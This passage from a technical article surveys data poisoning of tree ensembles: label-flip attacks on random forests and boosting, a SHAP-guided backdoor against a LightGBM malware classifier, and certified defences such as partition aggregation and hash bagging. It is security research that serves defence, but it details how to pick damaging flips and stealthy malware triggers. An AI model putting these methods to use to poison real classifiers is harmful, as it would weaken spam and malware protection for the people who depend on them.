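| Spambase | 15 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.94, 0.81 |
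| Breast-Cancer | 14 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96, 0.71 |

After the attack, accuracy on Musk2 is 0.88, only 0.03 higher than a model would score by never predicting "musk", because 85% of the molecules belong to the larger class. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that the poisoned forest correctly identifies only about 50 of the roughly 200 musks in the test set.

The early-stopping version did more damage than the full search on Musk2. This can happen because the greedy attacker chooses the most damaging flip available at each step, and these flips together are not always the most damaging set.

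It is harder to say how much of the damage came from knowing the learner. Calzavara and colleagues compared Timber with two attacks that choose which labels to flip from the data alone. One uses an entropy-based score, and the other uses distances after dividing the examples into two clusters. Both finish within seconds, and both did less damage than Timber on every dataset. Random flips did so poorly that the researchers left them out. On Musk2, however, the better of the two attacks still lowered F1 from 0.88 to 0.49. This was about four fifths of the drop in F1 that Timber caused, and almost three quarters of the drop from the early-stopping version.

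The size of the budget is part of the reason. Ten per cent of the Musk2 training set is about 528 examples. The attacker took them all from one class, and the reported scores are possible only if that was the smaller class, the musks, which has about 790 training examples. About two thirds of the musks were therefore mislabelled. The same calculation gives about 40% of the smaller class on Wine and a quarter of the spam on Spambase. With so many false labels in one class, even a crude choice of flips does serious harm. An attacker who could flip only a few labels would have more need to choose them carefully, but would also do less damage overall.

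### Two defences

Calzavara and colleagues then trained forests on the poisoned data with each of two defences. Paudice and colleagues published the first along with their greedy attack. It finds the nearest neighbours of every training example and, if a large enough share of them have the same label, gives the example that label. The idea is that the most harmful flips tend to lie deep inside the region of their true class, where most of their neighbours have the correct label. In the original tests, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by between 2.8 and 6.0, and relabelling brought it back close to the level for clean data.

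The second defence is hash bagging, which Chen and colleagues proposed. It replaces the random samples of ordinary bagging with samples chosen by a hash function, which limits how many members of the ensemble can learn from any one example. Here the members were 5 to 40 forests, each trained on 2.5 to 20% of the data, and they decided by majority vote. With 40 forests, a flipped label reaches one forest on average if each trains on 2.5% of the data, and eight if each trains on 20%.

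| Dataset | Timber, relabelling | Timber, hash bagging | Early stopping, relabelling | Early stopping, hash bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On average, each defence raised the poisoned forests' F1 by about 0.15, leaving it about 0.16 below that of forests trained on clean data. F1 recovered almost fully on Breast-Cancer, but that dataset is so easy that a tree with a single split reaches an F1 of 0.95.

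The weak result on Musk2 is expected given the number of flips. Relabelling relies on correctly labelled neighbours, and if two thirds of the musks carry the wrong label, the neighbours of a correctly labelled musk may well outvote it. Hash bagging spreads the flips across the forests but doesn't reduce the proportion of false labels. If 40 forests each train on 2.5% of the data, each gets about 132 examples, of which about 13 have false labels, the same 10% as before. Voting usually relies on most members training on clean data, which fails when the attacker has 528 flips and there are only 40 members.

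Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings of each defence that gave the best F1 on validation data, which favours the defender. The attacker prepared the flips for a forest with no defence, so Timber is a white-box attack on the forest but not an adaptive attack on the defended system. An attacker who expected relabelling could include it in every trial and discard any flip that the neighbours would reverse.

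The 0.16 that remained may also overstate the attack's success. Paudice and colleagues found that relabelling slightly raised the error even on clean data, and a forest that learns from a fortieth of the examples would probably do worse even without poison. Calzavara and colleagues report no results for the defences on clean data, so readers can't separate the harm done by the defence from the harm done by the attack.

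### Would it work on a larger forest?

Forests in use are usually larger than the ones Timber attacked, and their trees often learn from different samples of the data. scikit-learn, for example, grows 100 trees by default and gives each its own bagging sample. In the forests Timber attacked, every tree learned from the whole training set, including every flip, and the trees differed only in which features they had considered. With bagging, a given flip would be missing from about 37% of the samples. Some samples would include it two or three times, so that one flip changed the counts by two or three, and the four gains in the first table don't cover those cases.

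Computing time should not be much of an obstacle. If the time grew in proportion to the number of trees, Timber would need about a day on the same server for a Musk2 forest of 100 trees instead of 7 trees.

The greedy search may work less well on a larger forest. With 7 trees, a vote of four to three is reversed when one tree in the majority changes its vote. With 100 trees and a vote of 80 to 20, thirty have to switch before the majority is gone, and a single label flip will hardly ever cause that. Many trial flips would then show no loss of accuracy, which would give the attacker little basis for choosing between them, much as a zero gradient would. The attacker could instead measure how far each flip narrows the vote margin. Paudice and colleagues used a similar approach in which the attacker maximises the average loss, which changes slightly with each flip even when no prediction changes.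 It is unclear how well this would work on forests, as no attack tailored to trees seems to have been tested on a forest of ordinary size.

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, provides newer evidence from a less specialised attack on forests of 100 trees trained on up to 15,000 examples. The attacker trained a surrogate model and gave false labels to the examples it classified most confidently. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, flipping 10% of the labels this way lowered the forest's accuracy from 76.8% to 63.1%. Random flips at the same rate lowered a forest's accuracy by only 0.2 points on images of digits, but because the datasets differ, this comparison overstates the effect of choosing which labels to flip. Still, the loss of almost 14 points shows that averaging over 100 trees does not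 cancel out well-chosen flips. The suggested explanation is that false labels on the clearest examples change splits near the top of the trees. This is compatible with Timber's assumption that one flip rarely changes the root, because here the attacker changed up to 1,500 labels at once. However, nobody checked which splits had changed, and the results come from only three random seeds.

An attacker who can alter features as well as labels can exploit the splitting rule more easily. For example, a node might hold 450 ordinary messages labelled "legitimate" and 50 messages that contain a secret phrase and are labelled "spam". The node's entropy is 0.47. Splitting on the phrase separates the two labels perfectly, so its gain is also 0.47. No other split can have a higher gain, so the tree learns the backdoor. At the root, where both classes have plenty of other messages, the phrase would explain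 only a small part of the labels. Splits on ordinary features would usually come first, so the tree would treat clean inputs much as before. Random feature selection delays the split on the phrase, which must be among the features considered at a node, but a tree that keeps splitting until its leaves are pure has many nodes where this can happen.

Random forests are easy to backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), poisoning 5% of the training images made a random forest misclassify every test image containing the trigger in a dataset of handwritten digits, and 99.2% of them in a dataset of clothing pictures. This did not reduce accuracy on clean images. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the training images, accuracy on clean images fell by half a percentage point for the digits and a tenth of a point for the clothing.

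## What changes when the members are trained one after another?

A false label harms each tree in a random forest separately, but in boosting it tends to gain influence as training goes on, because each new member concentrates on earlier mistakes and mislabelled examples are usually among them. The attacker also needs to know less, because basic boosting draws no random samples and the ensemble can be reproduced from the data, the algorithm and the settings, without a seed.

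### One round of AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, describe AdaBoost, the algorithm they had introduced four years earlier. It gives every training example a weight, and all the weights are equal at the start. Let $y_i$ be the label of example $i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and let $h_t(x_i)$ be the prediction of member $t$, also $+1$ or $-1$. The error $\epsilon_t$ is the total weight of the examples that member $t$ misclassifies. AdaBoost then computes

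$$\alpha_t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t},\qquad D_{t+1}(i)=\frac{D_t(i)\,e^{-\alpha_t y_i h_t(x_i)}}{Z_t}.$$

$D_t(i)$ is the weight of example $i$ in round $t$, and $Z_t$ rescales the new weights so that they add up to 1. The member's voting weight, $\alpha_t$, is larger for more accurate members. The final prediction is the sign of $\sum_t\alpha_t h_t(x)$.

Suppose there are 100 messages, each with weight 0.01, and the first member misclassifies ten of them. Then $\epsilon_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_1=\tfrac12\ln 9\approx1.10$. AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the ten misclassified messages by $e^{\alpha_1}=3$ and divides the other 90 by 3, which gives 0.03 and about 0.0033. All 100 weights now add up to 0.6, so rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.05 and about 0.0056. The ten misclassified messages now carry half the total weight. After every round, the messages that the newest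 member misclassified carry half the total weight, whatever its error was.

Suppose one of the ten is a spam message that an attacker has labelled "legitimate". The second member gets the other nine right but still classifies this one as spam, and it also misclassifies 27 of the remaining 90. Its weighted error is 0.2. The mislabelled message began with 1% of the total weight and now has 12.5%, as much as 36 of the messages that both members classified correctly. A third member can reduce its error considerably just by fitting that one false label.

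Freund and Schapire noted that the examples with the highest weights often turn out to be mislabelled or ambiguous, so an engineer can find such examples by looking at the weights. They also warned that emphasizing hard examples can make the ensemble worse when there are many such outliers, as Thomas Dietterich had shown in experiments.

### Gradient boosting fits what is left over

Gradient boosting keeps a running score $F(x)$ for each example and trains the next tree to predict how far the current score falls short. For a spam filter that uses logistic loss, with labels 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, the shortfall is the residual

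$$r_i=y_i-p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F(x_i)}},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of spam that the ensemble currently assigns to message $i$. After fitting a tree to the residuals, the algorithm adds a fraction of its output to $F$ and repeats.

If the ensemble gives 20 similar spam messages a probability of 0.95, the 19 with correct labels each have a residual of 0.05. The one with a false label has a residual of −0.95, which cancels the other 19. While all 20 stay in the same leaf, the filter still classifies them as spam. The harm occurs when a later tree separates the mislabelled message from the others, since this split reduces the loss. The ensemble then learns to classify messages on that side of the split as legitimate, including any future spam.

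Logistic loss may be safer than AdaBoost's exponential loss because its residuals never exceed 1 in size, whereas AdaBoost's weights, before rescaling, grow exponentially with how badly the ensemble misclassifies an example. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) notes a common belief that LogitBoost, an early booster based on logistic loss, is less sensitive to false labels than AdaBoost, but adds that LogitBoost also fails when many labels are false.

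### A theorem about random noise

AdaBoost and LogitBoost each minimise a penalty summed over the training set. If $y$ is an example's label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $F(x)$ is the ensemble's weighted vote, then $yF(x)$ is positive when the ensemble classifies the example correctly, and larger when the correct vote is more decisive. AdaBoost's penalty is $e^{-yF(x)}$ and LogitBoost's is $\ln(1+e^{-yF(x)})$. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, call a penalty $\phi$ a convex potential if it is convex, never increases, has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approaches zero as $yF(x)$ grows.

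"Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters" proves that for every convex potential and every noise rate $\eta$ between 0 and ½, there is a small dataset that a booster using that potential can learn perfectly from clean labels. But if each label is flipped independently with probability $\eta$, the booster misclassifies half of the examples. Stopping the training early does not prevent this. Neither does limiting the sum of the voting weights in advance, although the error is then only arbitrarily close to half.

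The main construction uses two members $h_1$ and $h_2$ with outputs between −1 and 1, four examples whose true label is $+1$, and a small positive number $\gamma$.

| Example | Copies | Output of $h_1$ | Output of $h_2$ | Score $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1 | 1 | 0 | $\alpha_1$ |
| Puller | 1 | $\gamma$ | $5\gamma$ | $\gamma(\alpha_1+5\alpha_2)$ |
| Penalizer | 2 | $\gamma$ | $-\gamma$ | $\gamma(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$ |

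The first member alone classifies all four examples correctly, so with clean labels the booster can keep raising $\alpha_1$. With noisy labels, a large $\alpha_1$ incurs a large penalty. Under AdaBoost's penalty with $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a tenth of the large-margin labels are now $-1$, and each adds a penalty of $e^{\alpha_1}$. At $\alpha_1=10$ they would add about 2,200 to the total, while the lowest achievable total for all four examples is about 3.5. The best value of $\alpha_1$ is only about 1.1.

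That leaves the other three examples with scores close to zero unless $\alpha_2$ grows. Raising $\alpha_2$ increases the puller's score five times as fast as it decreases each penalizer's, and the total penalty is lowest at $\alpha_2\approx10.4$. Each penalizer then has a score of $0.01\times(1.1-10.4)\approx-0.09$, which is on the wrong side of zero.

Long and Servedio also tested a version whose members answer only yes or no. They generated 100 datasets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 features. Before noise was added, a majority vote of the features would classify every example correctly. They then flipped 10% of the labels at random. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, a variant with a gentler penalty.

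### What the theorem means for a chosen attack

An attacker can always flip labels at random, so with the same budget it can do at least as much harm on these datasets as the noise does. The theorem doesn't identify the most harmful flips, but in this construction all the damage comes from flipping the large-margin labels. If the noise affected only the pullers and penalizers, the booster could still give $h_1$ a large weight and classify everything correctly.

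Suppose the dataset has 4,000 examples in the same proportions, with $\gamma=0.01$, and the attacker flips one large-margin label. AdaBoost's penalty is then lowest at $\alpha_1\approx3.9$ and $\alpha_2\approx15.3$, and the ensemble misclassifies all 2,000 penalizers. Choosing which label to flip helps the attacker only a little here, since a random flip hits a large-margin example a quarter of the time. It would matter more on data where flipping a label rarely has this effect.

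However, real attackers cannot design the clean data, whereas Long and Servedio chose theirs to suit the penalty and the noise rate. The result also depends on what the members can express. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure comes from the restriction to linear separators, meaning weighted sums of fixed members, rather than from the loss or the algorithm. The four examples support this, because a tree with two splits can put the large-margin example, the puller and the penalizers in separate leaves. Each leaf then gets its own score, which is positive as long as most of its labels are correct.

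The theorem therefore has little bearing on gradient boosting with trees of several splits, although papers often cite it as if it covered every booster with a convex loss. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects many such citations. Flexible trees have a different weakness, because a tree that can isolate a group of clean examples can also isolate and fit a mislabelled one.

Some boosters tolerate random noise. Long and Servedio mention boosters that arrange their members in a branching program, where each member's answer determines which member comes next, and these can handle any noise rate below one half. BrownBoost uses a non-convex penalty and in effect stops fitting examples that seem too hard, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* reports experiments in which this helped. Smooth boosting is more relevant to poisoning because Servedio proved in 2003 that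 it tolerates even malicious noise, though only up to a rate that depends on how accurate the members are.

### One flip disturbs every later tree

An attacker who wants the most harmful flips on real data would have to search for them. Calzavara and colleagues explain that Timber's shortcut of retraining only part of each tree doesn't carry over to gradient boosting, because a flip meant for one tree can also change the earlier trees, and with them the errors that the tree under attack is trained to correct.

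In AdaBoost, flipping one label can change the weight of every message the second member trains on. In the example with 100 messages, suppose the attacker flips the label of one message that the first member had classified correctly, and the member itself stays the same. It now misclassifies eleven messages instead of ten, so its error is 0.11. Each misclassified message gets a weight of 0.0455. Without the flip, the weight would have been 0.00556 for the flipped message and 0.05 for each of the other ten. The weight of each correctly classified message is 0.00562 instead of 0.00556.

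In gradient boosting, if flipping a label leaves the first tree's structure unchanged, it still changes the value of at least one leaf. Every example in that leaf gets a new score and so a new residual. The second tree chooses its root split using these residuals, and its outputs carry the change to the third. Many splits may stay the same, since one label among thousands changes the sums only slightly. But the attacker can't reuse a subtree just because the flipped example never reaches it, since other examples in that subtree may have new residuals.

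The attacker generally has to retrain the whole sequence to measure the exact effect of a flip. A greedy search that trains 2.5 million trees to attack a single decision tree would train 250 million to attack an ensemble of 100 boosted trees. The trees within each ensemble must also be trained in order, although the attacker can test different flips in parallel. These requirements slow the search but do not protect the learner. Calzavara and colleagues leave an attack on gradient boosting to future work.

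### A backdoor in a boosted malware classifier

An attacker can avoid this search by using a trained model to find which features matter. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) did this against LightGBM, a widely used gradient-boosting library. Security companies often train classifiers on files that the public submits to shared platforms, where several antivirus engines determine the labels. An attacker can therefore submit files but can't choose their labels, so the poison consists of correctly labelled harmless programs that all contain the trigger, a particular combination of feature values.

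The attacker chooses the combination using SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among the features and show how strongly each one pushes it towards "malware" or "harmless". One strategy picks influential features and gives them values for which the model has low confidence. A stealthier strategy imitates combinations that already occur in real harmless programs.

The target model had 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each. It was trained on EMBER, a public dataset whose training set has 600,000 labelled Windows programs, half of them malware, with 2,351 features per program. The poison made up 1% of the training set, or 6,000 programs. Severi and colleagues added the trigger to malware that the clean model had detected and measured how much of it the poisoned model still detected.

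| What the attacker knows and can change | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge, any features, 8 in the trigger | under 3% |
| Features and data but not the model, with a neural network as surrogate, 16 in the trigger | about 18% |
| Can only query the model, and only 17 features can be changed | 45% |
| 17 changeable features, a surrogate model, a fifth of the data and the stealthier strategy | about 89% |

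An attacker with full knowledge, using the best strategy, pushed detection below 50% by poisoning only 0.25% of the training data. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average. An attacker who knew the type of model but had only a fifth of the data did about four percentage points worse. Restricting the attacker to the 17 features that the researchers' tool could change in an arbitrary Windows program weakened the attack, but doubling the poison to 2% made up for most of the loss. The weakest attacker in the table could also compensate with more poison, lowering detection to about 60% when 4% of the data was poisoned.

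These results show that boosted trees are easy to backdoor, but not that boosting is the reason. The attack doesn't use the order in which the trees are trained. Severi and colleagues designed it to work on any model that uses the same features, and it also succeeded against a neural network on the same data, a random forest that classified PDF files and a linear classifier of Android apps. The neural network was harder to backdoor than LightGBM and needed a larger trigger. The experiments can't separate the effect of boosting from the effect of using trees, because they don't include a random forest trained on EMBER. Boosting could plausibly make the attack more effective when the trigger makes harmless programs look suspicious, since their residuals would then be large and later trees would fit them.

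Three defences gave mixed results against attackers limited to the 17 features. The most successful was an isolation forest, which looks for unusual examples, applied to the 32 most important features. Against the strategy that uses influential features and uncertain values, it removed all 6,000 poisoned programs and raised detection from 56% to 99%, but it also removed about 11,500 clean programs. Against the stealthier strategy, it found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned programs, and detection stayed near 83%. The stealthier attack did less damage even without the defence, so the attacker had to accept a weaker attack to avoid the filter.

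### Attacks since then

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) proposes a more selective backdoor for malware classifiers. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) poisons a gradient-boosted classifier trained on EMBER to cause errors of any kind. The poison consists of files that various tools had altered to evade a trained classifier, and its effect varied greatly with the tool. The files were not designed to exploit how boosting learns, so the experiment does not test what a white-box attacker could achieve.

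A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no white-box poisoning attack specific to boosted trees. One may exist, since the search did not cover conference papers or code published elsewhere. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, from September 2026, compares logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, but includes no boosted model.

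## How many votes can an attacker change who knows how the data are divided?

In boosting, one false label can disturb every later member. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, instead lets each training example influence only one member. This makes it possible to prove how much poisoning a given prediction can withstand, whatever algorithm the members use.

### From votes to a certificate

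The hash function splits the training set into $k$ parts, one for each member. Suppose a mail provider uses 50 members to classify messages, and an attacker inserts or deletes one training message. Every other training message stays in its part, so at least 49 members are unchanged, and at most one of the votes on any given message changes.

After $\rho$ insertions or deletions, the winning class has lost at most $\rho$ votes and any other class has gained at most $\rho$. Seven changes can therefore bring the count to 23 against 22 at worst, and the message is still spam. Eight might bring it to 22 against 23. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes on input $x$, no attack with up to

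$$\bar\rho(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions and deletions can change the result. The term $\mathbf{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if class $c'$ wins ties against $c$, and 0 otherwise. In the example it makes no difference, because $(30-15)/2$ and $(30-16)/2$ both round down to 7.

A modification counts as two changes, since the altered message may be assigned to a different part, so the certificate covers only three modifications. If the hash ignores the label, as Levine and Feizi's does, an example with a flipped label stays in the same part, and the certificate covers seven flips.

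The theorem applies to any two training sets, so the provider doesn't need a clean copy of the data. If members trained on possibly poisoned mail vote 30 to 15 to 5, then members trained without the poison would have reached the same verdict if the attacker made no more than seven changes. The guarantee also covers backdoors if the provider counts the votes on the message with the trigger in it.

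### What the attacker may know

The proof assumes a limit only on the number of changes the attacker makes to the training data. The attacker may know the hash function, the training data, the settings, the seeds and every trained member of the ensemble, and may have unlimited computing power.

An attacker who knows the hash can send each of eight new messages to a different part, and can choose parts whose members vote "spam". If the messages were assigned at random, they would reach between seven and eight different parts on average, and only four or five of the members trained on those parts would have voted "spam". The certificate already assumes that every message reaches a different part whose member votes "spam", so it remains valid if the hash leaks.

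It also assumes that one changed example lets the attacker dictate a member's vote. Such a proof is called a black-box certificate because it uses only the members' votes and ignores how they learn, even though the attacker is white-box. One changed example may not give the attacker that much control over a real member, in which case the true limit is higher. Certificates that take account of how the members learn can sometimes show this.

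### The cost of small parts

The certificate for a vote among $k$ members can never exceed $k/2$. In the tests of Timber, 40 forests voted, so a certificate could have covered at most 20 label flips, but the attacker made 528 on the Musk2 data. Dividing the data into more parts raises this limit but leaves each member less data to learn from.

Levine and Feizi measured this on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

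| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
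| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, voting raises accuracy from about 50% for individual members to 93% for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 1,000 members classifies fewer than half of the images correctly, so there is no median certificate.

The certified budgets are small. The MNIST budget of 509 images is 0.85% of the training set, and the CIFAR-10 budget of nine images is 0.018%. Attack experiments commonly use budgets of 1% or more, so for most datasets the certificates do not cover the attacks that researchers test. Those attacks may still fail, but the proof does not guarantee it.

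The median also does not show that the best number of parts depends on how much poison the defender expects. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble with 250 parts is less accurate on clean data than the one with 50, but it certifies correct predictions against 20 changes for 34% of the test images, compared with 19% for the smaller ensemble.

### When the attacker can change only labels

If users can mislabel messages but can't add or alter any, every member can safely learn from all the messages without their labels. Levine and Feizi's label-flip version does this with images. It first learns a general description of the images from the whole training set, ignoring the labels. Each member then uses the labels in its own part to learn which descriptions belong to which class.

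This makes the members much more accurate. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, each member is trained with only 50 labels but is right 76% of the time instead of 23%, and the vote is right 89% of the time. The median certificate is 392 label flips, compared with 175 for the best earlier method. It is 645 flips on MNIST with 3,000 parts and 176 on the traffic signs with 400 parts.

This version can also divide the data more evenly. Since the attacker can't add or remove images, the defender can sort them and assign them to the parts in turn, without the risk that one insertion moves all the rest to different parts. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, using this method instead of hashing raised the median certificate from 606 to 645.

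An extreme case uses only the digits 1 and 7. The 13,007 training images fall into two clusters, and each of 13,007 members gets a single label, which it uses only to decide which cluster is which digit. The vote is right on 95.5% of the test images, and every one of those correct predictions is certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all labels. An attacker who could insert images would instead target the clustering, which all the members share and the certificate does not cover.

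### Samples that overlap

In bagging, one poisoned example may reach several members or none. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* derives a certificate for this case by considering all the samples that bagging could draw. Let $p_l$ be the share of possible samples that produce a member voting for the winning class, and $p_s$ the same share for the runner-up. If each sample consists of $k$ draws with replacement from $n$ examples, the share of samples that contain none of $r$ particular examples is $(1-r/n)^k$. Apart from small rounding terms, the prediction is safe against $r$ changes if

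$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{modifications:}\quad & 1-(1-r/n)^k < \tfrac12(p_l-p_s),\\
\text{deletions:}\quad & 1-(1-r/n)^k < p_l-p_s,\\
\text{insertions:}\quad & (1+r/n)^k-1 < p_l-p_s.
\end{aligned}
$$

To change a prediction by modifying examples, the attacker must affect at least half as many votes as the margin. Deletions do less harm because every sample that bagging can draw after a deletion was already possible before it. The attacker can remove votes but can't add new ones, so each affected vote narrows the margin by one instead of two. With 60,000 examples, samples of 100 and a margin of 0.8, the formulas certify the prediction against 305 modifications, 353 insertions or 957 deletions.

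These limits are the best possible if nothing is known about how the members learn. For any larger number of changes, some learning algorithm gives the same vote shares on clean data, but an attacker could cause a tie or a wrong answer.

The defender cannot train a member on every possible sample, so they train perhaps 1,000 members and estimate the vote shares from those. The certificate is therefore probabilistic. In the experiments, the chance that it was wrong for even one of 10,000 test images was at most 0.1%. For a service that keeps receiving new inputs, the risk of at least one false certificate grows over time.

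With 1,000 members, each trained on a sample of 100 images, this method certified correct predictions for 91.1% of MNIST test images against any 100 modifications, deletions or insertions. Deep Partition Aggregation with 1,200 parts certified 92.1% against 100 insertions or deletions, and 86.5% against 100 modifications, each of which counts as two changes in this scheme. Which scheme looks better therefore depends partly on the type of change the attacker makes, but the two experiments also used different neural networks.

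Dividing the data into separate parts exposes only slightly more members to flipped labels than an ideal form of random sampling would. Levine and Feizi considered 60,000 examples, 50 labels per member and 200 label flips. Random samples would contain a flipped label 15.4% of the time, while with separate parts the flips can reach at most 16.7% of the members. The second figure assumes that no two flips land in the same part, which changes the result only slightly because they rarely do.

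The theorem for bagging concerns the vote over all possible samples, but a real ensemble uses a limited number of them. An attacker who knows the seed, and therefore which samples the defender will draw, could look for the examples that appear in them most often.

### Attacking many predictions at once

Each of these certificates protects a single prediction. Suppose an attacker can insert one message, which could change the verdict on either of two test messages, but only by corrupting a different member of the ensemble for each. Neither prediction has a certificate, but the attacker can change only one of them. An availability attack has to use the same poison for every prediction, so counting the predictions without certificates overstates the damage it can do.

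Chen and colleagues calculate the damage directly for an ensemble whose samples are fixed and known. They give each of the $N$ training examples a variable $P_i$, which is 1 if the attacker modifies it and 0 if not. With $S_i$ as the set of members trained on example $i$, the attacker controls the members in

$$C=\bigcup_{i:\,P_i=1}S_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}P_i\le r.$$

For each test input, the winning class loses the votes of all controlled members that had voted for it, and a rival class can receive the votes of every controlled member. The prediction counts as changed if any rival can then win. The attacker chooses the $P_i$ to change as many predictions as possible. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, and it is hard to solve exactly when there are many test inputs and classes.

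A defender can get a safe approximation by splitting the test inputs into groups and solving the problem separately for each group. This amounts to assuming the attacker can use different poison for each group, so the total is an upper bound on the damage. With one input per group, the method gives the ordinary certificates.

One experiment used 35,211 customer records from a bank's telephone marketing and an ensemble of 20 members, each trained on a separate twentieth of the data. Of 10,000 test predictions, 401 have no certificate against a single insertion or deletion, but the integer program shows that no single change can alter more than 282 of them. With five changes, the figures are 5,314 and 5,070, so counting certificates overstates the possible damage by a smaller proportion. An attacker with more changes has many more combinations to choose from, and some of them come close to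 changing every vulnerable prediction.

On CIFAR-10 with 50 members, the full program was too large to solve in the time allowed, and splitting it into groups gave a better guarantee. When the attacker's budget was a quarter of the number of members, counting certificates guaranteed that 4,229 of 10,000 predictions would stay the same. The unfinished full program raised this to 4,290, and the split version raised it to 4,826.

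### The examples that reach the most members

An attacker who poisons the training data of more than half of the members can overturn even a unanimous vote. Finding the smallest set of examples that reaches this many members is a covering problem, in which each example covers the members trained on it.

If 100 members are each trained on a random sample of 500 different examples from the same 10,000, an example is in five samples on average, but by chance about five examples are in 14 or more. An attacker who knows the samples can start with the example that is in the most of them, then repeatedly look for the one that adds the most new members. The first four choices typically add about 15, 13, 12 and 11 members, or 51 in total. Four or five deletions are therefore enough to change the samples of a majority of members, assuming that the samples otherwise stay the same. If the defender redrew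 the samples by position in a list, one deletion could change nearly all of them.

Chen and colleagues designed hash bagging to remove this unevenness. In this case, it would use five hash functions, each dividing the data into 20 parts of about 500 examples. Each of the 100 parts trains one member. Every example is in exactly five parts, one for each hash function, so ten deletions can reach at most 50 members. That is exactly half, so the attacker needs 11. With 10,000 examples to choose from, it is easy to find 11 that affect mostly different members.

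| | Random samples of 500 | Hash bagging, about 500 each | Separate parts, about 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members trained on one example | 5 on average, at most about 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Deletions needed to reach 51 members | 4 or 5 | 11 | 51 |
| Modifications needed to reach 51 members | 4 or 5 | 6 | 26 |

Hash bagging loses almost all of its advantage if the attacker modifies examples. An altered example leaves five parts and may enter five others, so it can affect ten members. In random bagging with fixed samples, an altered example stays with the members that already had it.

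Chen and colleagues also state a general bound, that if no example reaches more than $\Gamma$ members, the attacker needs at least $N/(2\Gamma)$ examples, where $N$ is the size of the training set. For hash bagging in this case that would be 1,000, which can't be right, because 11 are enough. By their own definitions, the chosen examples must together reach more than $G/2$ members, where $G$ is the number of members, and each reaches at most $\Gamma$, so the attacker needs more than $G/(2\Gamma)$ examples. Here that is more than 10, which agrees with the count above. The $N$ looks like a misprint, and it does not affect the integer program, which counts the members directly.

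The unevenness made a large difference in their experiments. On the bank data with 20 members, ordinary bagging could guarantee 4,449 of 10,000 predictions against one change and none against two. Hash bagging could guarantee 9,718 against one change and 9,209 against two.

### What overlap can add

Against a complete takeover, the 100 overlapping members of hash bagging are no better than 20 members with separate parts of 500 examples, because the attacker must make 11 deletions in both cases. But overlap can help when votes are closer. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* relies on the fact that members trained on the same example do not all vote the same way.

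In Finite Aggregation, each example reaches a known group of $d$ members. Taking over a member that voted for the winner can narrow the vote margin by two, a member that voted for a third class by one, and a member that already voted for the runner-up not at all. If $a$ members of the group voted for the winner and $b$ for the runner-up, one poisoned example can therefore narrow the margin by at most

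$$2a+(d-a-b)=d+a-b,$$

which is less than $2d$ unless the whole group voted for the winner. To certify a prediction against $r$ changes, the defender adds up the $r$ largest of these numbers and checks that the sum does not exceed the margin, less one if the runner-up would win a tie.

Suppose 100 members vote 69 to 31 for spam, a margin of 38, and each example is used to train five of them. If one change could always narrow the margin by 10, by flipping all five votes, the prediction would be safe against three changes. But if every group of five contains at least one member that already votes "legitimate", a change narrows the margin by at most 8, and the prediction is safe against four.

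The attacker looks for groups in which nearly every member voted for the winner, and small groups of that kind are common. Larger groups resemble the whole ensemble more closely, which probably explains why the gain grows with $d$. The table shows the share of test images with correct and certified predictions in the settings where the gain was largest.

| Dataset and number of changes | Separate parts | $d=8$ | $d=32$ | Members at $d=32$ |
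|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 300 changes ($k=1{,}200$) | 77.1% | 77.3% | 80.2% | 38,400 |
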